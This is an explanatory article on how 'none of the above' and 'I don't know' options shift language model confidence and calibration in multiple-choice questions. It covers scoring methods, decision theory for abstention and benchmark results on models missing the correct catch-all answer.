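# How "none of the above" and "I don't know" options distort language model confidence

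## What is a language model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer?

A language model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer is the probability it gives to the option it picks. Researchers use it to test whether the model is wrong more often when its confidence is lower, and programmers use it to decide whether software can act on an answer or a person should check it first. Confidence depends on the list of options as well as the question. Options such as "none of the above" and "I don't know" change it, and the change is not always justified.

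The question "What is the capital of Australia?" could offer four options: Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Each is a substantive option, meaning an answer that makes a specific claim, and a question with only substantive options is a forced choice. Two other versions of the question each add a fifth option, "none of the above" in one and "I don't know" in the other. The probabilities below are made-up values for a rather weak model. A strong model would put nearly all its probability on Canberra.

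| Option | Four cities only | With "none of the above" | With "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The added option | – | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The model picks Canberra every time, but its confidence falls from 70% to 60% to 50%, even though it has received no new information about Australia. Whether any of these figures is right depends on how it was produced and on what the extra option means.

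### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the prompt labels the options with letters and asks for a letter only, a researcher can keep the logits of those letters and apply the softmax to them alone:

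$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, and the sum runs over all the letters. Logits of 2.00, 3.25, 1.08 and −0.30 produce the first column of the table. For Canberra, $e^{3.25}$ is about 25.8, the four exponentials add up to 36.9, and 25.8 / 36.9 is 0.70. A fifth letter adds a fifth term to the denominator, so Canberra's share falls even if its logit doesn't change. The logits may also change, because the prompt now contains a different list.

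Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's larger models gave trustworthy probabilities when the prompt showed the options and the model answered by letter. They would not expect this without a visible list, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer in different words, and the probability is split between them. Letters remove that problem, but the softmax over letters discards any probability the model put on other tokens. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found that the discarded share was usually small for two open models. Qwen3.8-27B put a median of 0.997 of its probability on the valid answer codes and Gemma-4-E4B put 1.000 there, and for 99% of questions the share was at least 0.93.

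Anyone with access to the logits can also rescale them by dividing each one by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. This flattens or sharpens the probabilities without changing the ranking of the options. At a temperature of 2.5, Canberra's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.44. Kadavath and colleagues used this temperature on models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Those models had looked badly overconfident, and the adjustment largely corrected this on three evaluations.

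A model can instead state its confidence in words. When the prompt asks for an answer and a percentage, the model might write "Canberra, 80%". This works even when outsiders can't see the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the stated percentage changes with the phrasing of the prompt, and that it reflects both how uncertain the model is and how well it expresses that uncertainty. They also cite findings that, for models trained to follow instructions, the stated percentage is sometimes more accurate than the raw probabilities.

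Another method that needs only the model's text output is to sample answers repeatedly and measure how often they agree. If a model is asked the same question 20 times, drawing its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and answers "Canberra" 14 times, its confidence is 14/20, or 0.70. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20}$, or about 0.10. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes about 525 samples. For a model that replies with only a letter at temperature 1, sampling just approximates the softmax probability. It is worthwhile when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because different samples can then reach different letters through different reasoning.

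Decision models return the probabilities directly. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe them as models that read an input and a set of typed questions and return a probability distribution over the caller's declared options for each question, in one pass and without generating text. TypeSafe AI launched the first, Jev, in September 2026. Almeida (2026), the company's founder, presents it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as a component for ordinary software, which needs a value to branch on rather than prose. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) describes a typical run in which Jev read a support ticket about failed payouts and returned a probability of 0.97 for "billing" out of four teams, and 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day.

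Competitors came quickly. Rafe and Das list open models such as Laya, Kev and Nimble-9B, and a public leaderboard that runs 70 open decision models and reproductions of Jev. In October, *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on Microsoft-Decision-1, which similarly rates fixed answer options. Microsoft (2026) followed it with version 1.1 in November. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) documents a similar service built on the model gpt-6-luna.

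The word "confidence" can mislead here because Jev returns a value with that name in addition to its probabilities. Deußer and colleagues give its formula as $(K p_{\max} - 1)/(K - 1)$, where $K$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. The value is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. A top probability of 0.70 gives a confidence of 0.60 with four options and about 0.63 with five. It is therefore a mistake to compare this value across lists of different lengths or with another model's top probability.

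### Calibration, and how to score it

None of these procedures guarantees that a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Calibration describes many answers together, so it can't be used to tell which of them are wrong. It is also specific to a particular set of questions. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) stresses that a decision model's interface does not make it calibrated, and that users must check calibration on each new task.

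The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is a group and $N$ the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows.

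| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. Average confidence over all ten answers is 0.75, close to the accuracy of 0.70, but grouping the answers shows the overconfidence in the top group. Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, since one more correct answer in the top group would cut the ECE to 0.05.

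The Brier score takes the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and averages over all answers without grouping them. Lower is better. The ten answers above score about 0.22. A model that reports 0.70 every time and is right seven times in ten has an ECE of zero, though its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.22 above. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, whereas the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which a forecaster can minimize only by reporting the true probabilities.

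ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the predictions. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while Deußer and colleagues used fifteen groups of equal width, so their figures are not directly comparable. Different measures can also rank models differently on the same questions. In *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), a test of decision models that includes 72,811 multiple-choice questions, Jev 1.14 had a better ECE than JEV-27B-VL (0.026 against 0.038) and a better Brier score (0.159 against 0.194). But on log loss, which penalizes confident errors most heavily, JEV-27B-VL did better (0.445 against 0.476).

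For many well-known language models, the developer publishes no calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases or families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration in none of them.

### A forced choice assumes the answer is on the list

The softmax probabilities over the letters always add up to one, even when all four options are wrong. If Hobart replaces Canberra in the example with a logit of −0.50, and the other three logits stay the same, Sydney's probability becomes 0.63. The model may have excellent evidence that Sydney is not the capital, but the format has no option for rejecting all four answers.

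A forced-choice probability is thus conditional. It says how likely an option is given that the truth is on the list:

$$P(\text{option} \mid \text{truth on list}) = \frac{P(\text{option})}{P(\text{truth on list})}$$

Suppose someone else wrote the options for an obscure question, and there is an even chance that the right answer is among them. An option with a forced-choice probability of 0.70 then has a probability of 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35, of being right. Both probabilities are correct, but 0.70 applies only if the right answer is among the options.

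On most benchmarks the difference does no harm, because the question writers made sure that one option is right. Good calibration there means that the conditional probabilities are good. Kadavath and colleagues recognized that their result was limited because a model only needs to compare a few concrete options to do well. They wanted to find out whether it could judge each option on its own. In deployed software, there is often no guarantee that one of the options is right. If the options are billing, technical, account and sales, a ticket meant for the legal department still gets probabilities for those four that sum to one.

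Confidence measured by repeated sampling from the same list is also conditional on the listed options. A percentage that the model states in words may not be, since a model can pick Sydney and add that it is 5% sure. But without asking, the reader can't tell whether "70%" assumes that one of the four options is correct.

### Claims and acts

Choosing "none of the above" means claiming that every listed answer is wrong, while choosing "I don't know" means declining to answer. Test writers put both options at the bottom of the list, and both look like a way to avoid choosing one of the listed answers.

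"None of the above" is a catch-all option that is true when none of the substantive options is correct. It is false for the list with Canberra and true for the list with Hobart. Because the option is either true or false, researchers can check both a model's choice of it and the probability the model gives it. When a model gives it 15%, it should be the right answer about 15% of the time. CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, contains some requests that fit none of its 150 categories, and Deußer and colleagues gave Jev an explicit "out-of-scope" option for them. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of those requests, and when it chose the option it was right 94.1% of the time.

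"I don't know" is an abstain option, so a model that chooses it declines to answer. As an entry on a list of capitals, it makes no claim about Australia, although in conversation it can be true or false of the speaker. Whether declining is sensible depends on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with a skipped one. The 35% in the last column of the first table is the model's tendency to decline, so there is no frequency of correct answers it should match. Software can also handle abstention without listing it as an option. In the setup Rafe and Das study, the program accepts the top option if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person.

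Leaving out an "I don't know" option may distort a model's probabilities for the other options, even when those options cover every possibility, as "true" and "false" do. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on true/false questions whose exact probabilities were known by construction. Jev's answers behaved as if part of the probability belonged to a third, unlisted option, "I don't know". Recovering that part raised the median score for closeness to the true distribution from 0.771 to 0.978. The improvement is large, but such a correction may also compensate for errors unrelated to ignorance.

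The wording of an option does not always show which kind it is. If "unknown" is added to the four teams for the support ticket, it could mean that the ticket belongs to none of them, which an employee could check, or that the model can't tell which team it belongs to. The company needs another category in the first case, whereas somebody should read the ticket in the second. Decision models let the caller attach a sentence to each option saying when it applies, and an ordinary prompt can do the same. Without that sentence, a probability of 0.30 on "unknown" could reflect a judgment that no team fits, a refusal to sort the ticket, or a mixture of both.

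## How should probabilities change when "none of the above" or "I don't know" is added?

Adding "none of the above" should lower the probability of every substantive option in the same proportion, unless the new option provides evidence about the answer. Adding "I don't know" should not change the model's beliefs about which answer is correct, although it can change whether the model answers. Probability shifts that break either rule are distortions.

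Suppose a model's beliefs about a question are 0.40 for answer A, 0.20 for B, and 0.10 each for C and D. That leaves 0.20 for the possibility that the truth is something else. Three different lists should then produce these probabilities:

| Option | Forced choice | Catch-all added | Catch-all replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
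| D | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| None of the above | – | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The forced-choice column shows each belief divided by 0.80, the probability that the truth is on the list. This is conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs after learning a fact. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson say the rule requires that the fact become certain and that probabilities conditional on it stay the same. Here the fact is that the truth is on the list, which rules out "something else" but no part of A or B. According to *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), two events keep their relative likelihood when the evidence contradicts no part of either, so A remains twice as likely as B.

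Once the catch-all is added, the model no longer has to assume that one of the substantive options is right, so its probabilities return to what they were before that assumption. Confidence in A, the top option, falls from 0.50 to 0.40. This drop is not an error. In 1,000 questions of this kind, a substantive option is right in 800, and A is right in 400. A fair comparison of the two formats therefore uses renormalized confidence, which is an option's probability divided by the total probability of the substantive options. For A, that is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50, the same as without the catch-all.

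In the last column, "none of the above" is true if the answer is A or something else, so its probability should be 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. The wording is the same as before, but the claim is different because "the above" now refers to a different set of options.

If the prompt guarantees that one of A to D is right, the catch-all option should have a probability of zero and A should stay at 0.50. A model that gives the catch-all 0.20 is wrong, even if it takes that 0.20 from the four options in proportion to their original probabilities.

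### Abstaining is a decision

Beliefs alone don't settle whether a model should choose "I don't know". The scoring matters too. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining earns 0. If the best option has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a wrong-answer penalty of $c = 1$, the model should answer only if its belief in the answer exceeds a threshold of 0.50. Answering A at a belief of 0.40 earns 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 points on average, so the model should abstain. With $c = 0.5$, the threshold drops to 1/3 and answering A earns 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points on average, so the model should answer. With no penalty, the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response when right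 answers earn 1 point and wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, whatever the test-taker believes.

The $p$ in this rule is the probability that the option is right, which can be lower than the forced-choice confidence. At a penalty of 0.9, the threshold is 0.47, so a forced-choice confidence of 0.50 would favour answering A. But if the list is incomplete as often as the model believes, answering A loses 0.14 points per question on average.

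The same threshold applies to a catch-all. When it replaces A, its probability is 0.60, so even at $c = 1$ the model should claim that the listed answers are wrong rather than choose "I don't know".

Engineers first worked out this rule for machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) applied statistical decision theory to smudged or worn characters. Chow aimed to minimize the expected loss from the system's decisions, or its error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

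*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a modern statement of Chow's rule for two classes. An error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $d$, and the classifier answers only if the more likely class has a probability above $1-d$. The points scheme above is the same rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1+c$ points. Dividing both losses by $1+c$ gives $d = 1/(1+c)$, so the threshold $1-d$ is $c/(1+c)$.

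Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. Following a threshold of $t$ gives the best expected score when the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 point for a threshold of 0.50, 3 points for 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 points for 0.90. They note that some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the SAT, have long penalized wrong answers and state the scoring in their instructions. Without a stated threshold, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does may each score best under a different penalty, so a benchmark can't show which made better decisions.

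The probability a model puts on "I don't know" therefore reflects a policy for when to abstain, not a share of belief. With the beliefs in the example, a model that maximizes its expected score puts all its probability on "I don't know" at $c = 1$ and none at $c = 0.5$. Intermediate values can arise when the prompt mentions no penalty and the model imitates text by people who faced different penalties. At a belief of 0.40, abstaining has the higher expected score if the penalty is above 2/3. If 35% of those people faced such a penalty, the model could learn to abstain 35% of the time, a figure that would give information about how their exams were scored but not about the question.

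Suppose the same model is given options A to D plus "I don't know", and one of the four is guaranteed to be right. If it abstains with probability 0.35 and divides the other 0.65 in proportion to its beliefs, it picks A with probability 0.325. The probability that A is right is still 0.50, which renormalized confidence recovers (0.325 / 0.65).

A single abstention also shows only that the model's confidence was below some threshold. Researchers can learn more by varying the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers when its probability of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below. Researchers can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that one earlier training method failed to produce this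 ability.

### Luce's choice axiom

The theory of choice has its own version of the rule that A stays twice as likely as B. Luce's choice axiom, a form of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to be the same in every list that contains both. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, write it for an option $a$ on a list $S$ that is part of a longer list $T$:

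$$P(a \mid T) = P(a \mid S)\,P(S \mid T)$$

In the example, $S$ contains A to D and $T$ also contains the catch-all. A's probability on the longer list is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. Adding the catch-all lowers the probability of A by 0.10, B by 0.05, and C and D by 0.025 each.

Luce proved that a rule giving every option a nonzero probability satisfies the axiom only if each option has a fixed strength and its probability is that strength divided by the sum of the strengths on the list. A softmax has this form, with $e^{z}$ as the strength of an option with logit $z$, so it satisfies the axiom if each logit depends only on its own option. In an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, a logit may also depend on the other options, because the model reads the whole list before it computes the logits of the letters. Teng and colleagues designed Prism-1 to read each option with the question but without the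 other options.

The axiom is a good standard for substantive options, but it fails for the catch-all when the rest of the list changes. With A on the list, the catch-all and B should each get 0.20. When A is removed, the catch-all should get 0.60, three times as much as B. If its strength stayed fixed at 0.20, it would get only 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. A system that scores each option separately therefore can't give "none of the above" the right probability on every list unless it calculates that probability from the other scores.

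The axiom gives the wrong probabilities when a new substantive option joins a list that already has a catch-all. Suppose the 0.20 for "something else" includes 0.05 for answer E. Listing E should reduce the catch-all to 0.15 and leave A at 0.40. Under the axiom, E would take probability from all five options, and A would fall to 0.38.

Near-duplicate options are the best-known difficulty for the axiom. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, trace the objection to Debreu. In the version familiar from transport research, a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and then the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom predicts a probability of one third for each option, but the new bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less often. It would be more sensible for the car to keep one half and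 the two buses to share the rest, as a rival theory, elimination by aspects, predicts.

Adding a paraphrase of B should likewise leave A at 0.40 and divide B's 0.20 between the two wordings. If the split is equal, the ratio of A's probability to that of the original wording rises from 2 to 4, as it should. Teng and colleagues acknowledge this exception and call the axiom a requirement on decision models rather than a law.

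### What an added option can reveal

An option can also change the odds because its presence is evidence. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell Luce and Raiffa's story about a customer who chooses fish over steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer believes that only good restaurants serve snails or can cook a steak, so the snails are evidence that the steak will be good. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this menu-based information and see nothing irrational in the switch.

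"None of the above" can be informative in the same way, because a question-setter may add it more often when the list is incomplete. Suppose it appears on 90% of the lists that lack the right answer and 30% of those that contain it. Bayes' rule then raises the catch-all from 0.20 to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.30} = 0.43.$$

A falls to 0.29 and B to 0.14. The catch-all becomes the most likely answer, but A is still twice as likely as B because the evidence is only about whether the list is complete.

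Other habits of question-setters would also change the ratio. Suppose they add the catch-all mostly to trick questions, where the tempting answer is wrong. If A is the tempting answer, it should lose a larger share of its probability than B. An observer who doesn't know how the setter chose the options can't tell this sensible response from a distortion. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded from such cases that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives or values.

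Philosophers disagree about a related question, which is how probabilities should change when a person thinks of a possibility they had never considered. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone who has only thrillers and comedies in mind thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, then realizes it could be a drama. Under a rule called Reverse Bayesianism, German should stay twice as likely as French. Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this, since a new possibility can change how the old ones relate to each other. If the cinema's dramas are mostly French, for instance, the ratio of German to French should fall. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a theory must explain how the set of possibilities changes before it can specify how the probabilities should change.

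The dispute matters most when the added option is a substantive answer the model did not expect. A catch-all usually names a possibility to which the model already assigned some probability, 0.20 in the example. Experimenters can remove most of the ambiguity by stating in every prompt, whether or not it includes the option, how they built the lists. If they add "none of the above" to questions at random and the prompt says so, its presence is no evidence about the answer.

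### Tests for distortion

The simplest test compares renormalized confidence with and without the added option. Teng and colleagues renormalize over the original options in both cases and take half the sum of the absolute differences. The result is zero if the ratios between the original options' probabilities are unchanged. For the Canberra question in the first table of the previous section, adding "none of the above" produces a difference of about 1 percentage point, which rounding could explain. Adding "I don't know" produces a difference of about 7 points, because Canberra's renormalized confidence rose from 0.70 to 0.77 even though its raw probability fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

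Rajput and colleagues track the logarithm of the ratio between the right answer and its strongest rival. Jev can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so they ran every list twice to separate real shifts from noise. They also averaged over both orders of the two answers, so that a preference for the first position would cancel out. (Jev failed the test, as did a language model that read all the options in one prompt.)

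A second test uses additivity, the rule that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B when only one can be true. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) merges two options into one and checks whether the merged option receives the sum, which is 0.60 in the example. The decision models tested usually gave it less. A catch-all that replaces A also merges two possibilities, so it should receive A's old probability plus its own.

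Suppose the replacement gets only 0.45. Someone who treats the model's probabilities as fair prices would pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if A is true, and 0.20 for a bet that pays 1 if none of A to D is true. They would also sell, for 0.45, a bet that pays 1 in either case. The payouts cancel, so they lose 0.15 whatever the truth is.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) applies the same reasoning to yes/no questions. A model's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to one, and so should its separate probabilities for all the labels if exactly one of them must apply. In the example, the yes/no probabilities for A to D should total 0.80, with the remaining 0.20 belonging to the catch-all. A yes/no probability of 0.40 for A doesn't contradict a forced-choice confidence of 0.50, because only the forced choice assumes that the correct label is listed.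 The paper avoids this problem by stating in each question that exactly one of the labels applies.

Neither test needs an answer key, and a model can pass both without being accurate. For example, a model can pass by assigning a probability of 0.20 to each of the four options and to "something else" on every question, even though those probabilities don't indicate which answer is correct.

Checking whether the catch-all is right as often as its probability implies requires an answer key. The usual ECE can miss errors in that probability because it is calculated only from the option the model picks, which is A in the example. The test must also include questions where the catch-all was not the model's top choice.

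Whether a model gives "none of the above" too much or too little probability depends on how often the right answer is missing, which the experimenter decides on most tests. If the right answer is missing from half the questions, a model that assigns probabilities as if it were missing from one in five will give "none of the above" too little, even if the model is accurate on the subject. The same model will give it too much on a benchmark where the right answer is always listed. Stating the proportion in the prompt helps researchers distinguish errors caused by assuming the wrong rate from errors in judging the options.

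## What do models do when "none of the above" is the right answer?

Models often pick a wrong answer when the right one is "none of the above". Nearly every model tested becomes less accurate when this option replaces the right answer, but the size of the drop varies widely. It averaged 39 percentage points for 28 older models on questions from school and university subjects. Four newer models, tested in 2026, missed the option on only 6% to 18% of questions from a medical exam.

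### Replacing option D

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test in 2022 on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, and they changed every option D to "none of the above". The new option was therefore right wherever the old option D had been right, which is about a quarter of the questions if each letter is right equally often.

The paper says accuracy fell "very significantly", but shows the loss only in charts, without exact figures. It also plots a calibration curve for option D alone, comparing the probability the models gave to D with how often D was right across all questions, including those where the model picked another letter. Calibration was much worse when D was "none of the above". Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against the option and chose it too rarely.

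The models might have treated "none of the above" as unlikely to be right, as it may be on many real exams, but a lack of evidence about how often it was right on this test can't be the whole explanation. Going from five solved examples in the prompt to twenty did not help. Kadavath and colleagues drew these examples at random from the test itself, so if the option is right a quarter of the time, about 24% of five-example prompts will include no case where it is right, while twenty-example prompts will almost always include several.

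The same models were well calibrated when the prompt proposed a single answer and asked whether it was true or false. That task is easier because rejecting a whole list takes several correct judgments. If a model recognizes each wrong answer as wrong 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will reject all three wrong answers in a list only 51% of the time.

Some of the altered questions were also faulty. If a question asks for the best of several imperfect answers, deleting the best one does not make "none of the above" correct. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this but thought the change made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

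### Twenty-eight models on MMLU

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first tried to remove the faulty questions. It kept only questions with a single exact answer and options that did not form a natural sequence. One excluded question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "fetus", and the other options are "zygote", "blastocyst" and "embryo". Without "fetus", "embryo" becomes a reasonable choice because it is the stage just before.

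GPT-4o applied these rules and agreed with human labels on 72.4% of a 200-question sample. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this sample, which must be a mistake, since kappa can't exceed the raw agreement. Some unsuitable questions probably remained, which would make models look worse than they are. The rules kept an average of 73% of the questions in science and mathematics subjects, but only 50% in the social sciences.

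The 28 models ranged from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, and all reasoned in writing before answering. Each question came in three versions: the original, one with "none of the above" replacing the right answer, and one with it replacing a randomly chosen wrong answer.

| Model | Original | Catch-all replaces the right answer | Catch-all replaces a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
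| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

Tam and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy when "none of the above" is correct as 30–50%. In percentage points, 20 of the 28 models fall in that range. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on these questions but still lost 25 points, while Claude 3 Haiku lost 60. Six models scored below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. Even a model with high accuracy on the original questions could drop sharply, as Qwen2.5-72B did when it fell from 93.1% to 53.1%.

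When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, average accuracy fell by only 6 points, and the models' ranking hardly changed. The loss shows that models sometimes choose the option wrongly, so they don't simply ignore it.

The drop was smallest in mathematics and among the largest in business ethics. The paper's abstract gives 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, whereas its main text gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues attribute the difference to how people and models solve such problems. In one mathematics question, a model can work out that a linear transformation sends the point (2, 1) to (1, 6) without looking at the options, notice that (1, 6) is missing and choose "none of the above". Business ethics questions require comparing the options, and one of them will usually look better than the rest.

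They also measured GPT-4o mini's confidence, using token probabilities when the model answered without reasoning first. Its mean confidence in the option it chose fell by 0.03 when "none of the above" was right. The largest fall was 0.06, in international law, and confidence rose by 0.01 in college mathematics. Stable confidence can be justified, since a model that is 95% sure of "fetus" should be at least 95% sure of "none of the above" once "fetus" is removed. But in the test where GPT-4o mini reasoned first, its accuracy fell by 40 points when "none of the above" was right. If its accuracy fell by a similar amount without reasoning, the model was wrong far more often but nearly as confident as before.

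### The same option on student exams

Students also find these questions harder. In a 2014 experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna, which Tam and colleagues cite, average scores fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was right. That 20-point drop is about half the average drop for the 28 models, although the questions were different. Tam and colleagues also draw a parallel with eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone from a police lineup even when the right response is to pick nobody.

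Exam researchers disagree about whether to use "none of the above" as an option. One objection is that students can get the mark without knowing the answer. A student who knows that Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are not the capital of Australia can choose "none of the above" without having heard of Canberra. Another objection is that students may remember the wrong answers they read, and a 2020 study by Blendermann, Little and Gray found that the option can impair learning even when students get feedback. In support of the option, Rich and Johanson found in 1990 that questions with it separated strong students from weak ones about as well as questions without it. The discrimination index, which is the difference between the success rates of high and low scorers, was 0.581 with the option and 0.584 without it.

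For models, the "none of the above" option made questions better at separating strong performers from weak ones. In science and mathematics, the discrimination index rose from 0.374 to 0.469 when "none of the above" was the right answer. This may be partly because many models had scored close to perfect on the original questions, which left little room to tell them apart. The higher index also doesn't show which ability the questions measure, since it would rise whether strong models were better at rejecting wrong answers or just more willing to choose "none of the above".

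### Medical questions in 2026

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, compared 23 models, including Jev, open decision models and ordinary language models. The whole study covered 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets. For the missing-answer test, they used 2,382 questions on clinical judgment, each with one accepted answer and more than three options. They replaced the right answer with "none of the above" and changed nothing else. Every model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

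| Model | Type | Original | Catch-all replaces the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.14 | Decision model | 77.7% | 66.3% |
| D3-27B | Decision model | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Language model | 78.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | Language model | 82.3% | 65.9% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | Medical language model | 72.1% | 51.1% |

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. D3-27B had the highest accuracy across all 15 datasets and changed its answers least when the researchers relabeled or reordered the options, yet its accuracy fell more here than Jev's did. Only Kev-4B and GLiNER2.5-Decide improved. GLiNER2.5-Decide's accuracy had little room to fall, since it had answered only 29% of the clinical judgment questions correctly in their original form.

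These losses are smaller than most of those on MMLU, but the models, questions and prompts all differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better models.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested models that reason before answering. It used questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers is correct." On 100 questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked a wrong answer 6% of the time, Grok 4.3 11%, GPT-5.5 12% and Claude Opus 4.8 18%. All four had answered at least 92% of the original questions correctly. The prompt made the test easier by telling the models that one option might say the answer was not listed, and to select it if appropriate. A run with 300 questions gave similar rates, from 8% to 16%.

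On MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same four models picked a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time. The original MedMCQA questions may simply be harder for models. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 answered 83% of a sample of 500 correctly.

When they replaced the right answers in that sample with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time. GPT-4o chose it most often, at 38%, and Llama 3 8B least often, at 16%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognize missing information. However, their replacement is closer to an abstain option than a catch-all. Removing an answer from the list doesn't remove any information from the question. If the right answer is aspirin, a model that works this out has all the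 information it needs, so every option on the list is false, including the replacement. GPT-5 may therefore have chosen the replacement so rarely because it read it literally.

Mean stated confidence ranged from 0.69 for GPT-5 to nearly 1.00 for Mistral-7B. GPT-5 picked a wrong answer more often than GPT-4o did, but wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 made up only 19% of all its answers, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. Llama 3 8B stated a mean confidence of 0.97, while its token probabilities averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from an even split across four options.

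### Missing legal authority

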